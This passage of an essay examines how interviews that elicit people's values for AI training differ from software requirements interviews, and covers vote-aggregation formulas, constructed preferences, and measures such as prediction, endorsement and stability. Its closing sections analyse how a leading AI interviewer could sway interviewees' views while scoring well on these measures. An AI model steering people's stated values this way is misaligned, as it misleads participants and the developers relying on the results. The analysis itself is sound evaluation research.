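An analyst planning a shop's booking software makes a serious omission by not asking how the shop takes bookings now. Zowghi and Coulin list existing systems and processes as a source of requirements. For many questions about AI models, the nearest thing to an existing system is a person in a similar role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. An interviewer could therefore ask a teacher what she did when a pupil wanted her to write his essay. Other questions have no such precedent, since no tutor has had to consider that millions of pupils would hear the same answer to a disputed question. A rater shouldn't mark the interviewer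 down for not asking about an existing system when nothing comparable exists.

**Requests for solutions.** The catalogues count asking the customer for solutions as an error, because the customer knows the problem and the developers are supposed to solve it. In value elicitation, proposing rules can be the whole task. Huang and colleagues asked participants to contribute principles for an AI chatbot. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants in OpenAI's exercise to rate criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and let them add their own. A rater who applied the catalogues literally would mark the central question of both exercises as an error. It would still be a mistake to ask a participant how to train the model to follow her rule. People don't always separate the rule from its implementation. Huang and colleagues removed the proposal that AI should report illegal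 activity, because rewriting the principles could not give the model the ability to do so.

**Assumed knowledge.** The shop owner is an expert on the subject of her interview, but laypeople asked how AI models should behave are unfamiliar with theirs. In pilot tests by Huang and colleagues, participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the researchers added 21 examples. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because the data had been poor without this filter even after other attempts to explain the topic. As a result, the sample doesn't include those people's views.

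Assumed knowledge can also give a company grounds to discount people's answers. OpenAI's participants judged single conversations and did not necessarily consider what would happen if a model behaved the same way with everyone. The company cited this as a reason to seek more deliberation and expert advice before making larger changes. An interviewer could have explained the issue and asked again, although an explanation can influence people too. One student team's question about security frightened the business owner into expressing concerns that the reviewer considered unnecessary. If an AI interviewer frightened the teacher with a question about misuse, a reader of the transcript could easily conclude that she was already worried about it.

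### Negotiating and counting

Stakeholders in a software project will disagree, and according to Zowghi and Coulin the analyst often has to mediate and find a compromise. Suppose the shop owner wants to take bookings on Mondays, but her mechanics want Mondays free to finish the weekend's repairs. After discussing it, they may agree to let customers drop off bicycles on Mondays but not wait for them, which neither side had proposed at the start.

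Thousands of interviewees can't negotiate in this way, so researchers usually combine their answers with a formula. The formula can affect the result as much as the interviews do.

One common way to train models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons in this way is equivalent to a Borda count. This is a voting rule under which an answer gets one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose five people rank three ways of responding to the boy:

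| | Refuse | Help him plan | Write the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people rank refuse, help, write | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Two people rank help, write, refuse | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Helping him plan wins. But if the interviewer had offered only refusing and helping him plan, refusing would have won by three votes to two. Including the option to write the essay changed the winner, even though it was nobody's first choice. In a software interview, an unnecessary option wastes a little time or, at worst, leads to an unwanted feature. With this formula, it can change which of two other options wins, even if everyone answers honestly.

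Huang and colleagues used another method. Participants voted on one another's statements, casting about 38 votes each. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They then used software to sort the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

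They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution (the written principles used in training) that Anthropic had been using for Claude. The cut-off score was 0.723. A statement that 85 per cent of each group supported would have just missed it, at 0.7225.

A large majority may not be enough for a statement to pass, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe this process as a kind of majority rule. Suppose group A has 800 members, of whom 95 per cent agree with a statement, and group B has 200, of whom 70 per cent agree. Overall support is 90 per cent, but the score is only 0.665, so the statement fails. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81 and passes, even if the remaining 10 per cent are the people it would harm. The formula protects a minority that votes as a bloc on many issues,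 but not one whose members are spread across both groups.

Hitzig and colleagues kept the disagreements in one version of their data. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious comment and another was to include the Islamic context. To score a model's answer with this version, they weight each criterion by its average rating, from −10 to 10, times the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. A second version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

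Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to counting everyone's judgements equally when deciding whether something is harmful. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their ratings will probably repeat it. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, or in some cases a veto, as copyright holders might have over the copying of their work. To apply such a rule, the company has to know how a question affects each person, so an interviewer that never asks about this has left out something essential. The questionnaire's closest statement is about not asking for information on the problem domain, but it was meant for facts about a business.

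Counting also makes unclear answers more harmful. Glinz and Wieringa call it terminological interference when stakeholders use the same word to mean different things. In a negotiation, the shop owner and her mechanics will probably discover that they mean different things by "urgent". But if two people vote for "AI should be respectful" with different ideas of respect, the formula counts them as agreeing. The same happens when an interviewer lets an unclear statement pass and a program later assigns it to a category.

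### How a mistake comes to light

Requirements elicitation produces a document that may become part of a contract, and the shop owner can refuse to sign it. She can also object when she sees a prototype, or ask for a change after using the system for a week. Zowghi and Coulin say that collecting a few unnecessary requirements at first is better than collecting too few, because prioritisation and negotiation come later.

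A person asked about values for AI training has fewer chances than a software stakeholder to correct how their answers are interpreted. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who voted for the first might well object to the second, because it would have the model choose a slightly more respectful answer over a more useful one. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the trained model followed its principles. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their views.

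The shop owner can compare the finished system with the document she signed, but the teacher can't tell what happened to her answer, even if she later sees a model write a boy's whole essay. The interviewer may have misunderstood her, other participants may have outvoted her, the company may have rejected the idea, or the model may have failed to follow the rule.

Companies can still correct mistakes without the participant's help. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company has revised repeatedly since 2024, partly in response to public feedback. Companies can also go back to participants. 685 people from OpenAI's exercise returned for a later study by Hitzig and colleagues, although they were asked to rank new answers, not to correct the rules.

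Interviewing many people can also correct for random mistakes. Suppose 60 per cent of people want the model to help the boy plan and 40 per cent want it to refuse. If the interviewer records the opposite of what people said in a random fifth of interviews, it will report 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent for helping, still a majority. If it makes this mistake with a fifth of the people who favour helping and with nobody else, it will report 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent, and refusing will appear to have majority support. A single misunderstanding can spoil the shop's booking system but hardly affects a large study. A consistent bias does more damage in the study, because no participant sees enough of the results to notice it.

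Ending an interview without a summary is therefore a more serious error with the teacher than with the shop owner, at least from the interviewee's point of view. The summary may be the teacher's only chance to correct the interviewer's account of her views.

### Software without a client

Much of this contrast comes from comparing the teacher with someone who has commissioned her own system. Requirements engineers also work on mass-market products, where nobody can approve the requirements on behalf of all the buyers.

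| | Client of a custom system | User of a mass-market product | Person asked about values for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for asking | Knows the business | Resembles likely buyers | Has a claim to be heard, and may know something relevant |
| Authority | Approves the requirements | Can decline to buy | Can advise |
| Selection | By role | From the target market | From users or the public |
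| Conflicts | Negotiation | The company chooses | A formula, and then the company chooses |
| Later correction | Prototype, sign-off, change requests | Trials, complaints, switching to a rival | Public feedback and complaints |

The interviews by Shen and colleagues belong in the middle column, which is much closer to the right-hand column than to the left. The interviewees were adults fluent in English who had experience with web and mobile apps. They received a $25 gift card for talking about how they find things such as a clinic, and none was commissioning an app. Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to learn the interviewees' preferences. They class these as non-functional requirements, meaning qualities a stakeholder wants a system to have. A value such as "AI should be respectful" fits that description well.

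Requirements engineers are also used to dealing with goals, incompatible demands and people who are absent from the discussion. They have the concept of a negative stakeholder because a system can harm people who never asked for it. The journal issue that Glinz and Wieringa introduce includes a debate on whether developers must give stakeholders what they want.

The difference is mostly one of degree, but that does not make premise 5 true. The 2019 questionnaire was designed for the left-hand column, and it would produce misleading scores even for the interviews in the middle one. An interviewer who asks someone how she chooses a clinic has no reason to ask who else has a stake in the project or what would make it a success, yet both omissions would count as errors on the questionnaire. The criteria that Shen and colleagues kept, on following up answers and wording questions, depend less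 on whether the interviewee is a client. Most of them apply to the teacher with little change. The main exception is the criterion against asking for solutions.

Even with mass-market software, a large difference remains in whom a request affects. A user who asks a company for larger buttons is mostly speaking about her own use of the product, but the teacher is proposing how a model should treat somebody else's grandson, who may have no say in it. Software for schools or welfare offices raises the same issue, but the catalogues were not based on interviews about such systems, and they do not list failing to ask how a proposal would look to the person it affects as an error.

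Companies could also make the two roles more alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise calls for fair deliberation among stakeholders. If the teacher could hear the objections of pupils and parents, revise her proposal and approve the final wording, she would have some of a client's authority. The questionnaire's statements about priorities, further stakeholders and a closing summary would then apply to her interview with little change.

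## What counts as success when preferences may form during the interview

Calling a leading question an error assumes that it moved someone away from an answer she already had. After a follow-up question, the retired teacher switched from favoring refusal to favoring guided help with the boy's essay. The interviewer may have uncovered a view she already held, or she may have formed it while answering. In the second case, there was no earlier answer to record or distort, so a rater needs another standard for judging the interview.

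Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when someone forms it while answering a question. Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) contrasts two assumptions researchers make. The first is that people already have an answer to any question about their values, so the researcher only has to ask clearly and avoid bias. The second is that people have a few basic values and must use them to work out what they think about anything unfamiliar. The first assumption is reasonable for choices people have often made and lived with. The teacher has marked thousands of essays, but she has probably never considered what a model used by millions of pupils should do.

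If people work out their answers on the spot, those answers depend partly on how the questions are asked. *Measuring Labile Values*, a review of research on values that are easily changed, warns that whoever asks the questions can add random error, systematic error or exaggeration.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in chips worth 25 cents:

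| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, once in 12 | (11 × 12 − 24) / 12 = 9 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 |

The gamblers first chose whether they would rather play a safer bet or a long shot. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* had reported the same pattern from three earlier experiments.

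People with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman would rather play the safer bet, but values the long shot at 16 chips and the safer bet at only 10, whether she is buying or selling. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 16 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 10. She ends up with neither bet and 6 fewer chips. Some participants kept to their answers even though this left them open to losing money repeatedly.

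The likely explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and adjust it downwards imprecisely. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In one later experiment, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were non-cash, such as a cinema pass, presumably because these prizes gave people no sum to start from.

Other researchers used bets of unequal average value with larger payoffs and still found a substantial share of reversals. This helps answer a possible objection to the casino study, that its bets had the same average value, so people had no real preference between them and any small influence could decide their choice. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the experiments, and still got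 reversals after controlling for them.

### When both questions are neutral

Slovic also reports a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Anyone who wrote a cost below the real one for the programme that saved more lives implied that it was too expensive. These answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen it.

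Neither version is a leading question, and a rater would have no reason to mark either as an error. Yet the answers suggest that most people put lives first when asked to choose, and that hardly anyone does when asked to fill in a number. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for a good reason, and saving lives is a better reason than saving money, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh the two amounts.

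An AI interviewer could have the same difficulty with the teacher. It might ask her whether a model should refuse to write the essay or help with it, or it might ask how much of the essay a model could write before it did the boy more harm than good. Both questions are fair, but her answers could imply different rules. The interviewer has to ask one question first, so there may be no neutral way to ask.

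Two Anthropic studies of people's hopes for AI show how hard it is to tell which result is right. In the Anthropic Public Record survey, 48 per cent of Americans picked curing diseases as one of their top three hopes from a list of 17. In the large interview study, Claude classed only 9.4 per cent of the answers to Anthropic's magic-wand question as mainly about solving society's problems, including disease. Much of the gap needs no psychological explanation, because the populations differed and each interviewee was counted in only one category. But even if both studies had covered the same people, it would not be obvious which figure to build a model on.

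### What people bring to the interview

Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences covers only options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The owner of the bicycle repair shop, for example, doesn't need to construct a preference about whether customers should ring her at three in the morning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of answers that people give when rating AI models' responses, from answers with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences.

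Someone can also hold a basic value firmly without having a rule for applying it. The teacher may have believed for forty years that pupils should learn to argue for themselves. If the interviewer reported that she cares about obedience to school rules instead, it would be wrong, even if her opinion about AI models was new. So the interviewer can still distort part of what she says, in the ordinary sense of the word.

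When an answer has to be constructed, some ways of constructing it are better than others. The teacher's second answer took account of what the boy would lose if the model refused, and her first did not. Slovic cites a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that researchers surveying the value of the environment should take people through the separate aspects of a choice and then combine them. The researchers would act as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering what is already there. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that if a doctor's way of presenting the options helps to form a patient's preference, the doctor is still responsible for the decision even when it is left to the patient. The same is true of a company that lets its AI interviewer present the options.

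Experience can also make preferences more consistent. Two groups of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. The shop owner gets similar feedback when customers fail to collect their bicycles, but the teacher gets very little because she never sees her rule at work.

### Tacit knowledge and new wishes in software interviews

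Software clients form preferences during interviews too, but they also have tacit knowledge. The two look similar in a transcript because in both cases the interviewee says something she had not said before. They differ in whether anything outside the interview can confirm what she says.

Suppose the shop owner always keeps one repair stand free on Fridays for commuters who need their bicycles for the weekend. She has done it for so long that she would not think to mention it. An analyst who spent a Friday in the shop would see it, so an interviewer who missed it has failed to record a fact. But if the interviewer asks whether customers should pay a deposit online, and she has never thought about deposits, observing the shop will not show what she should have answered. A prototype or a month's trial could show whether she is happy with deposits.

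*Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) argues that ambiguity can help an analyst find tacit knowledge. When an analyst notices that a customer's words could mean two things, asking about it often brings out something the customer had taken for granted. If the shop owner says "urgent" repairs go first, asking what she means may bring out the free stand on Fridays. It may also lead her to invent a definition on the spot, and the analyst can't tell which has happened without asking for a recent example.

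*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2023) reports a case that fits both explanations. Participants wrote down what makes an email address valid, as if specifying software. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". This person may have known about university addresses and forgotten them, or may have guessed at the rule and formed a new judgement on seeing the example. Either way, software built to the written rule would have rejected an address that the person accepted.

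### Leading questions, closed questions and assumed knowledge reconsidered

When someone had no answer before the interview, influence alone doesn't make a leading question wrong. The interviewer's "why?" influenced the teacher, and she would probably be glad of it. A better test is whether she would stand by her answer once she knew how the interviewer had influenced it. The interviewer could tell her, "I asked what he would lose if the model wrote the essay. I could have asked what he would lose if it refused. Does that change anything?" The original question did no harm if she says she had weighed both, but it did if she feels pushed.

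This test can miss an interviewer's influence because people may defend an answer they have already given, or may not realise what moved them. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning people to interviews that lean in opposite directions. Suppose 70 per cent favour refusal after one interview and 40 per cent after the other, and almost everyone stands by their answer when told about the slant. Almost everyone then passes the test, but the 30-point difference between the groups shows that the slant determined what a large share of them endorse.

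Closed questions look better if preferences form during the interview, because a list of options cannot hide a preference that does not exist yet. But the list does determine what the interviewee has to form a preference from. A rater would therefore have to check whether the options covered the main positions, whether the interviewee heard reasons for more than one of them, and whether she could reject them all.

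Assumed knowledge becomes a wider error here, because an interviewer can wrongly assume that someone has an opinion as well as that she knows the facts. Asking "What is your position on AI tutors?" pressures her to produce one. The interviewer could instead ask whether she has thought about the subject, explain what is at stake, and accept it if she is still undecided. Recording her as undecided may be more accurate than recording a definite rule.

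### Predicting later choices

If an interviewer has learned what someone wants, its notes should help predict that person's later choices. Li and colleagues based a test on this idea. In generative active task elicitation, their method, a language model questions a person, and a language model then uses the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. They used GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, for both steps. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address.

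The interviewer asked one of three kinds of question. On the subject of bread, they looked like this:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Example case | May you steal from a large company that would hardly notice, to feed your family? |
| Yes/no | Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child? |
| Open | How do hunger and poverty affect whether stealing bread is ethical? |

Some participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences, without an interviewer. In the task about articles, two other groups marked existing articles as interesting or not.

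Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 by the probability it assigned to the answer the person chose. If it predicted an 80 per cent chance of yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. They measured how far and how quickly the score rose above its level before any interview.

Yes/no questions did better than the written paragraph on all three topics, although the result for bread was not statistically significant. Open questions did particularly well for articles. For email addresses, only the example cases led to significantly better predictions than no interview. These results are evidence against treating every closed question as an error.

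It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because participants could type whatever they liked. One answered a yes/no question about bread with "No bc you are causing damage to the store". An interviewer that limited people to yes or no would have missed that reason. The test cases also required yes/no answers. People weigh things differently depending on the form of the answer, so questions in the same form as the test have an advantage they might not have if the goal were to write a policy. The score also rewarded speed, which favours questions that are quick to answer.

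Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. About the same share of people said yes to each test case whether GPT-4 had interviewed them or they had written a paragraph, which is some evidence against large shifts. But the bread task compared 91 people with 30, so a difference of up to about 20 percentage points on any one question could be chance. Shifts in opposite directions would also have cancelled out. And writing a paragraph makes people think too, so it may have changed the comparison group's preferences as well.

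A more recent study, *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), was much less encouraging. Versions of DeepSeek interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten questions about different areas of their psychology and then three to five follow-ups that quoted their own words. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

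| What GPT-5 or the researchers used | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| The full transcript | 40.0% |
| The ten main questions only | 39.5% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

An hour of conversation gave the model almost no information about how a particular person would settle a conflict between values. Adaptive follow-ups did not help either. For the 26 people who had also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the two versions reached 40.2 and 39.4 per cent accuracy. An audit by a different model found that in 85 per cent of the wrong predictions, the transcript contained nothing that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. Yet the same transcripts raised GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's personality types from 33 to 54 per cent, so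 they did contain information about what people are like.

The interview in this study did not ask about the dilemmas, whereas Li and colleagues asked people about bread and then tested them on bread. An interviewer meant to find out what a model should do with homework should therefore ask about homework and vary the case, rather than try to derive the answer from a person's life story. An adaptive follow-up is also not valuable just because it is adaptive, although the catalogues by Bano and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues both count missing follow-ups as errors.

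Measuring success by prediction makes later choices the standard, and people don't always accept that standard. In the first Anthropic interviews, all 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One musician said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that the software had most of the control. A model trained to predict the musician's behaviour would take even more control, while one trained on the stated wish would leave more decisions to the musician, who might then stop using it.

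People's descriptions of their behaviour can also differ from what they do. In the same interviews, 65 per cent of people described AI's main role in their work as collaboration and 35 per cent as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's records of how people use Claude showed an almost even split, 47 per cent to 49 per cent. An interviewer could therefore record every answer faithfully and still predict behaviour badly. The difference doesn't prove that anyone described their own work wrongly, because the two samples contained different people and the categories may not match exactly.

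### Asking people to endorse the result

Another approach is to show people a statement of their values and ask whether they recognise it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

1. The participant picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion.
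2. An interviewer based on GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a similar choice in the participant's own life, or about someone they admired.
3. The interviewer wrote a "values card", a short list of what the participant pays attention to in such a choice. The participant could edit it until satisfied.
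4. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether that person had become wiser.

The votes produced a moral graph, a map of 85 values with 100 links, each pointing from a value to one that a majority considered wiser in that situation. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card. Afterwards 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair position in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. Participants also reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them than at the start. The process therefore changed their values, or at least their understanding of them, and Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success.

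Endorsement is a sensible standard for constructed preferences because it does not require the person to have had the preference beforehand. But people can endorse a statement that leaves out what they most wanted to say. The process accepts only things a person pays attention to when choosing, so someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" cannot end with that. They might end with a card about helping the girl find an older person to talk to, and they may sincerely believe in it. Klingefjord and colleagues answer that people whose first message sounded ideological felt no less represented than the others. That is good evidence that the interviewer did not annoy them, but weaker evidence that the card contained their view.

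The stories are a clearer case of leading. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make the move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether it was one. They did this to explain what they meant by "wiser" and to let participants learn from one another. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. To find out, researchers could have GPT-4 write each story in both directions and show each version to half the participants. If majorities approved of both the move from value A to value B and the move from B to A, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling. Until someone does this, the near-absence of contradictions in the graph (it contained one small loop) is not strong evidence that the participants agreed, because GPT-4 chose the direction of each story.

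### Satisfaction with the interview

Companies often ask whether people liked being interviewed. Anthropic put three questions to participants after its first 1,250 interviews:

| | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the conversation (5 or more out of 7) | 97.6% |
| Felt it captured their thoughts (5 or more out of 7) | 97.0% |
| Would recommend this kind of interview | 99.1% |

These figures show that people found the interviews pleasant, which matters if a company wants them to come back. But they make it hard to tell a good interviewer from a better one, and they don't directly measure whether the interviewer changed anyone's mind. The question about capturing thoughts comes closest, but people were rating a conversation they had just had, not a written account of their views.

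An interviewee's satisfaction can prove little, as an example from early research on bets shows. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times they offered him the pair. Yet he had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and choices, he said yes.

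A subtler example comes from the large interview study, where many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what this would enable for them, other wishes came up. According to Anthropic, the wish to automate emails turned out to be "in actuality" a desire for more time with family. One worker in Colombia mentioned cooking with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

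That may be what these people cared about most, but they might have given the same answers if the question had put the idea in their heads. Asking what productivity is for implies that it is for something else, and few people would reply that they just enjoy clearing their inbox. Slovic describes a similar effect in an experiment where people chose cleaner air over a better computer, though they had put a higher price on the computer. The researchers thought having to choose had brought nobler reasons to mind. People would probably be equally satisfied with the interview whether the follow-up question uncovered a hope they already had or gave them a new one.

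Researchers could separate the two by asking half the participants a different follow-up, such as what they would like about doing their work better. If far fewer of those participants mentioned their families, the original question helped produce that answer. Researchers could also look at what people later do with the time they save. Anthropic has announced a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time, which could show whether users benefited from getting what they asked for.

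### Asking again later

Stability is the simplest of these measures. A researcher asks people the same question again some weeks later and counts how many give the same answer. A low figure suggests that they had no settled preference, or that the interviewer pushed them into one that did not last.

Unstable answers can change the results of a whole study. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two collections of human ratings of the kind that developers use to train models. Inconsistent raters were noisy and also tended to err in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that researchers should establish whether answers are preferences at all before combining them. That seems right, but removing inconsistent people is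 drastic, because some of them may be inconsistent because they find both sides persuasive.

Stability also affects how to read a prediction score. Suppose someone is leaning towards refusal but not settled, and would say "refuse" with a probability of 80 per cent whenever asked. Two of her answers will agree with a probability of

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

while a model that always predicts "refuse" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Some researchers divide accuracy by retest agreement, to allow for people's own inconsistency. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which simulated versions of people, built from two-hour AI interviews, did well on a comparison of this kind. In this example the ratio would be 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18, although the model has learned nothing about her except which way she leans. A ratio close to 1 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

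High stability doesn't show that an answer is right, either. The student with the two bets made the same choices each time and gave nearly the same prices, but his choices contradicted his prices. A good retest would change the form of the question, for example from a choice to a ranking of reasons. Even then, consistency is not enough. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that a language model standing in for a person could give perfectly consistent answers and still assign values that no person would. A change of mind can also be a good sign. If the teacher revises her view after talking to a former pupil with dyslexia, that doesn't mean the first interview failed.

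### How a leading interviewer would score

Suppose a friendly AI interviewer asks the teacher several questions about cheating, agrees with her replies and sums up her view in one elegant sentence. She had no firm opinion before the interview and now has one. She will probably approve the summary and say that the interview captured her thoughts and that she enjoyed it. Endorsement and satisfaction may be higher than if the interviewer had left her undecided.

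A prediction test on the same day may also favour the leading interviewer. Suppose 100 teachers talk to a neutral interviewer, and afterwards 50 favour refusal and 50 favour guided help. A model that reads the transcripts predicts 70 of their preferences correctly. Another 100 teachers talk to the leading interviewer, and 80 of them end up favouring refusal. A model can now predict 80 correctly by guessing refusal every time, without reading the transcripts.

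Comparing predictions with a guess of the most common answer, as Su and colleagues did, exposes this problem. With the neutral interviewer, that guess would be right 50 times, and using the transcripts adds 20 correct predictions. With the leading interviewer, it would be right 80 times, and the transcripts add none. Li and colleagues compared their predictions with those GPT-4 made before the interview, which would not have revealed the problem. But even Su and colleagues' stricter comparison works only if the interviewer pushes everyone the same way. An interviewer that strengthened each person's existing inclinations would make individuals easier to predict, and so would appear to elicit preferences well.

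A delay helps only if the influence fades. In the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, more than half the effect of a slanted conversation remained three weeks later. The table shows what to expect from each measure.

| Measure | Helps her form a view she keeps | Leads her, but the effect fades | Leads her, and the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement and satisfaction on the day | High | High | High |
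| Prediction of choices on the day | High | High | High |
| Prediction of choices a month later | High | Low | High |
| Same answer a month later | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Results from interviewers with opposite slants, a month later | Not applicable | Similar | Different |

Only the last row is evidence of lasting influence, and a single interview can't provide it. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to interviewers slanted in opposite directions, or to a third group that isn't interviewed. A month later, someone who didn't know which group each person was in would ask everyone the same questions in more than one form, and tell half of them about the slant before asking whether they wanted to reconsider. If 55 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another favoured refusal, a study with about 160 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting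 the difference.

If the groups' answers converged once people knew about the slant, a developer could reduce the harm by telling interviewees how the questions might have influenced them. If the answers still differed, the developer would have no basis for treating either figure as what people want. It could report both, or have people from the two groups hear each other's reasons and then ask them again.
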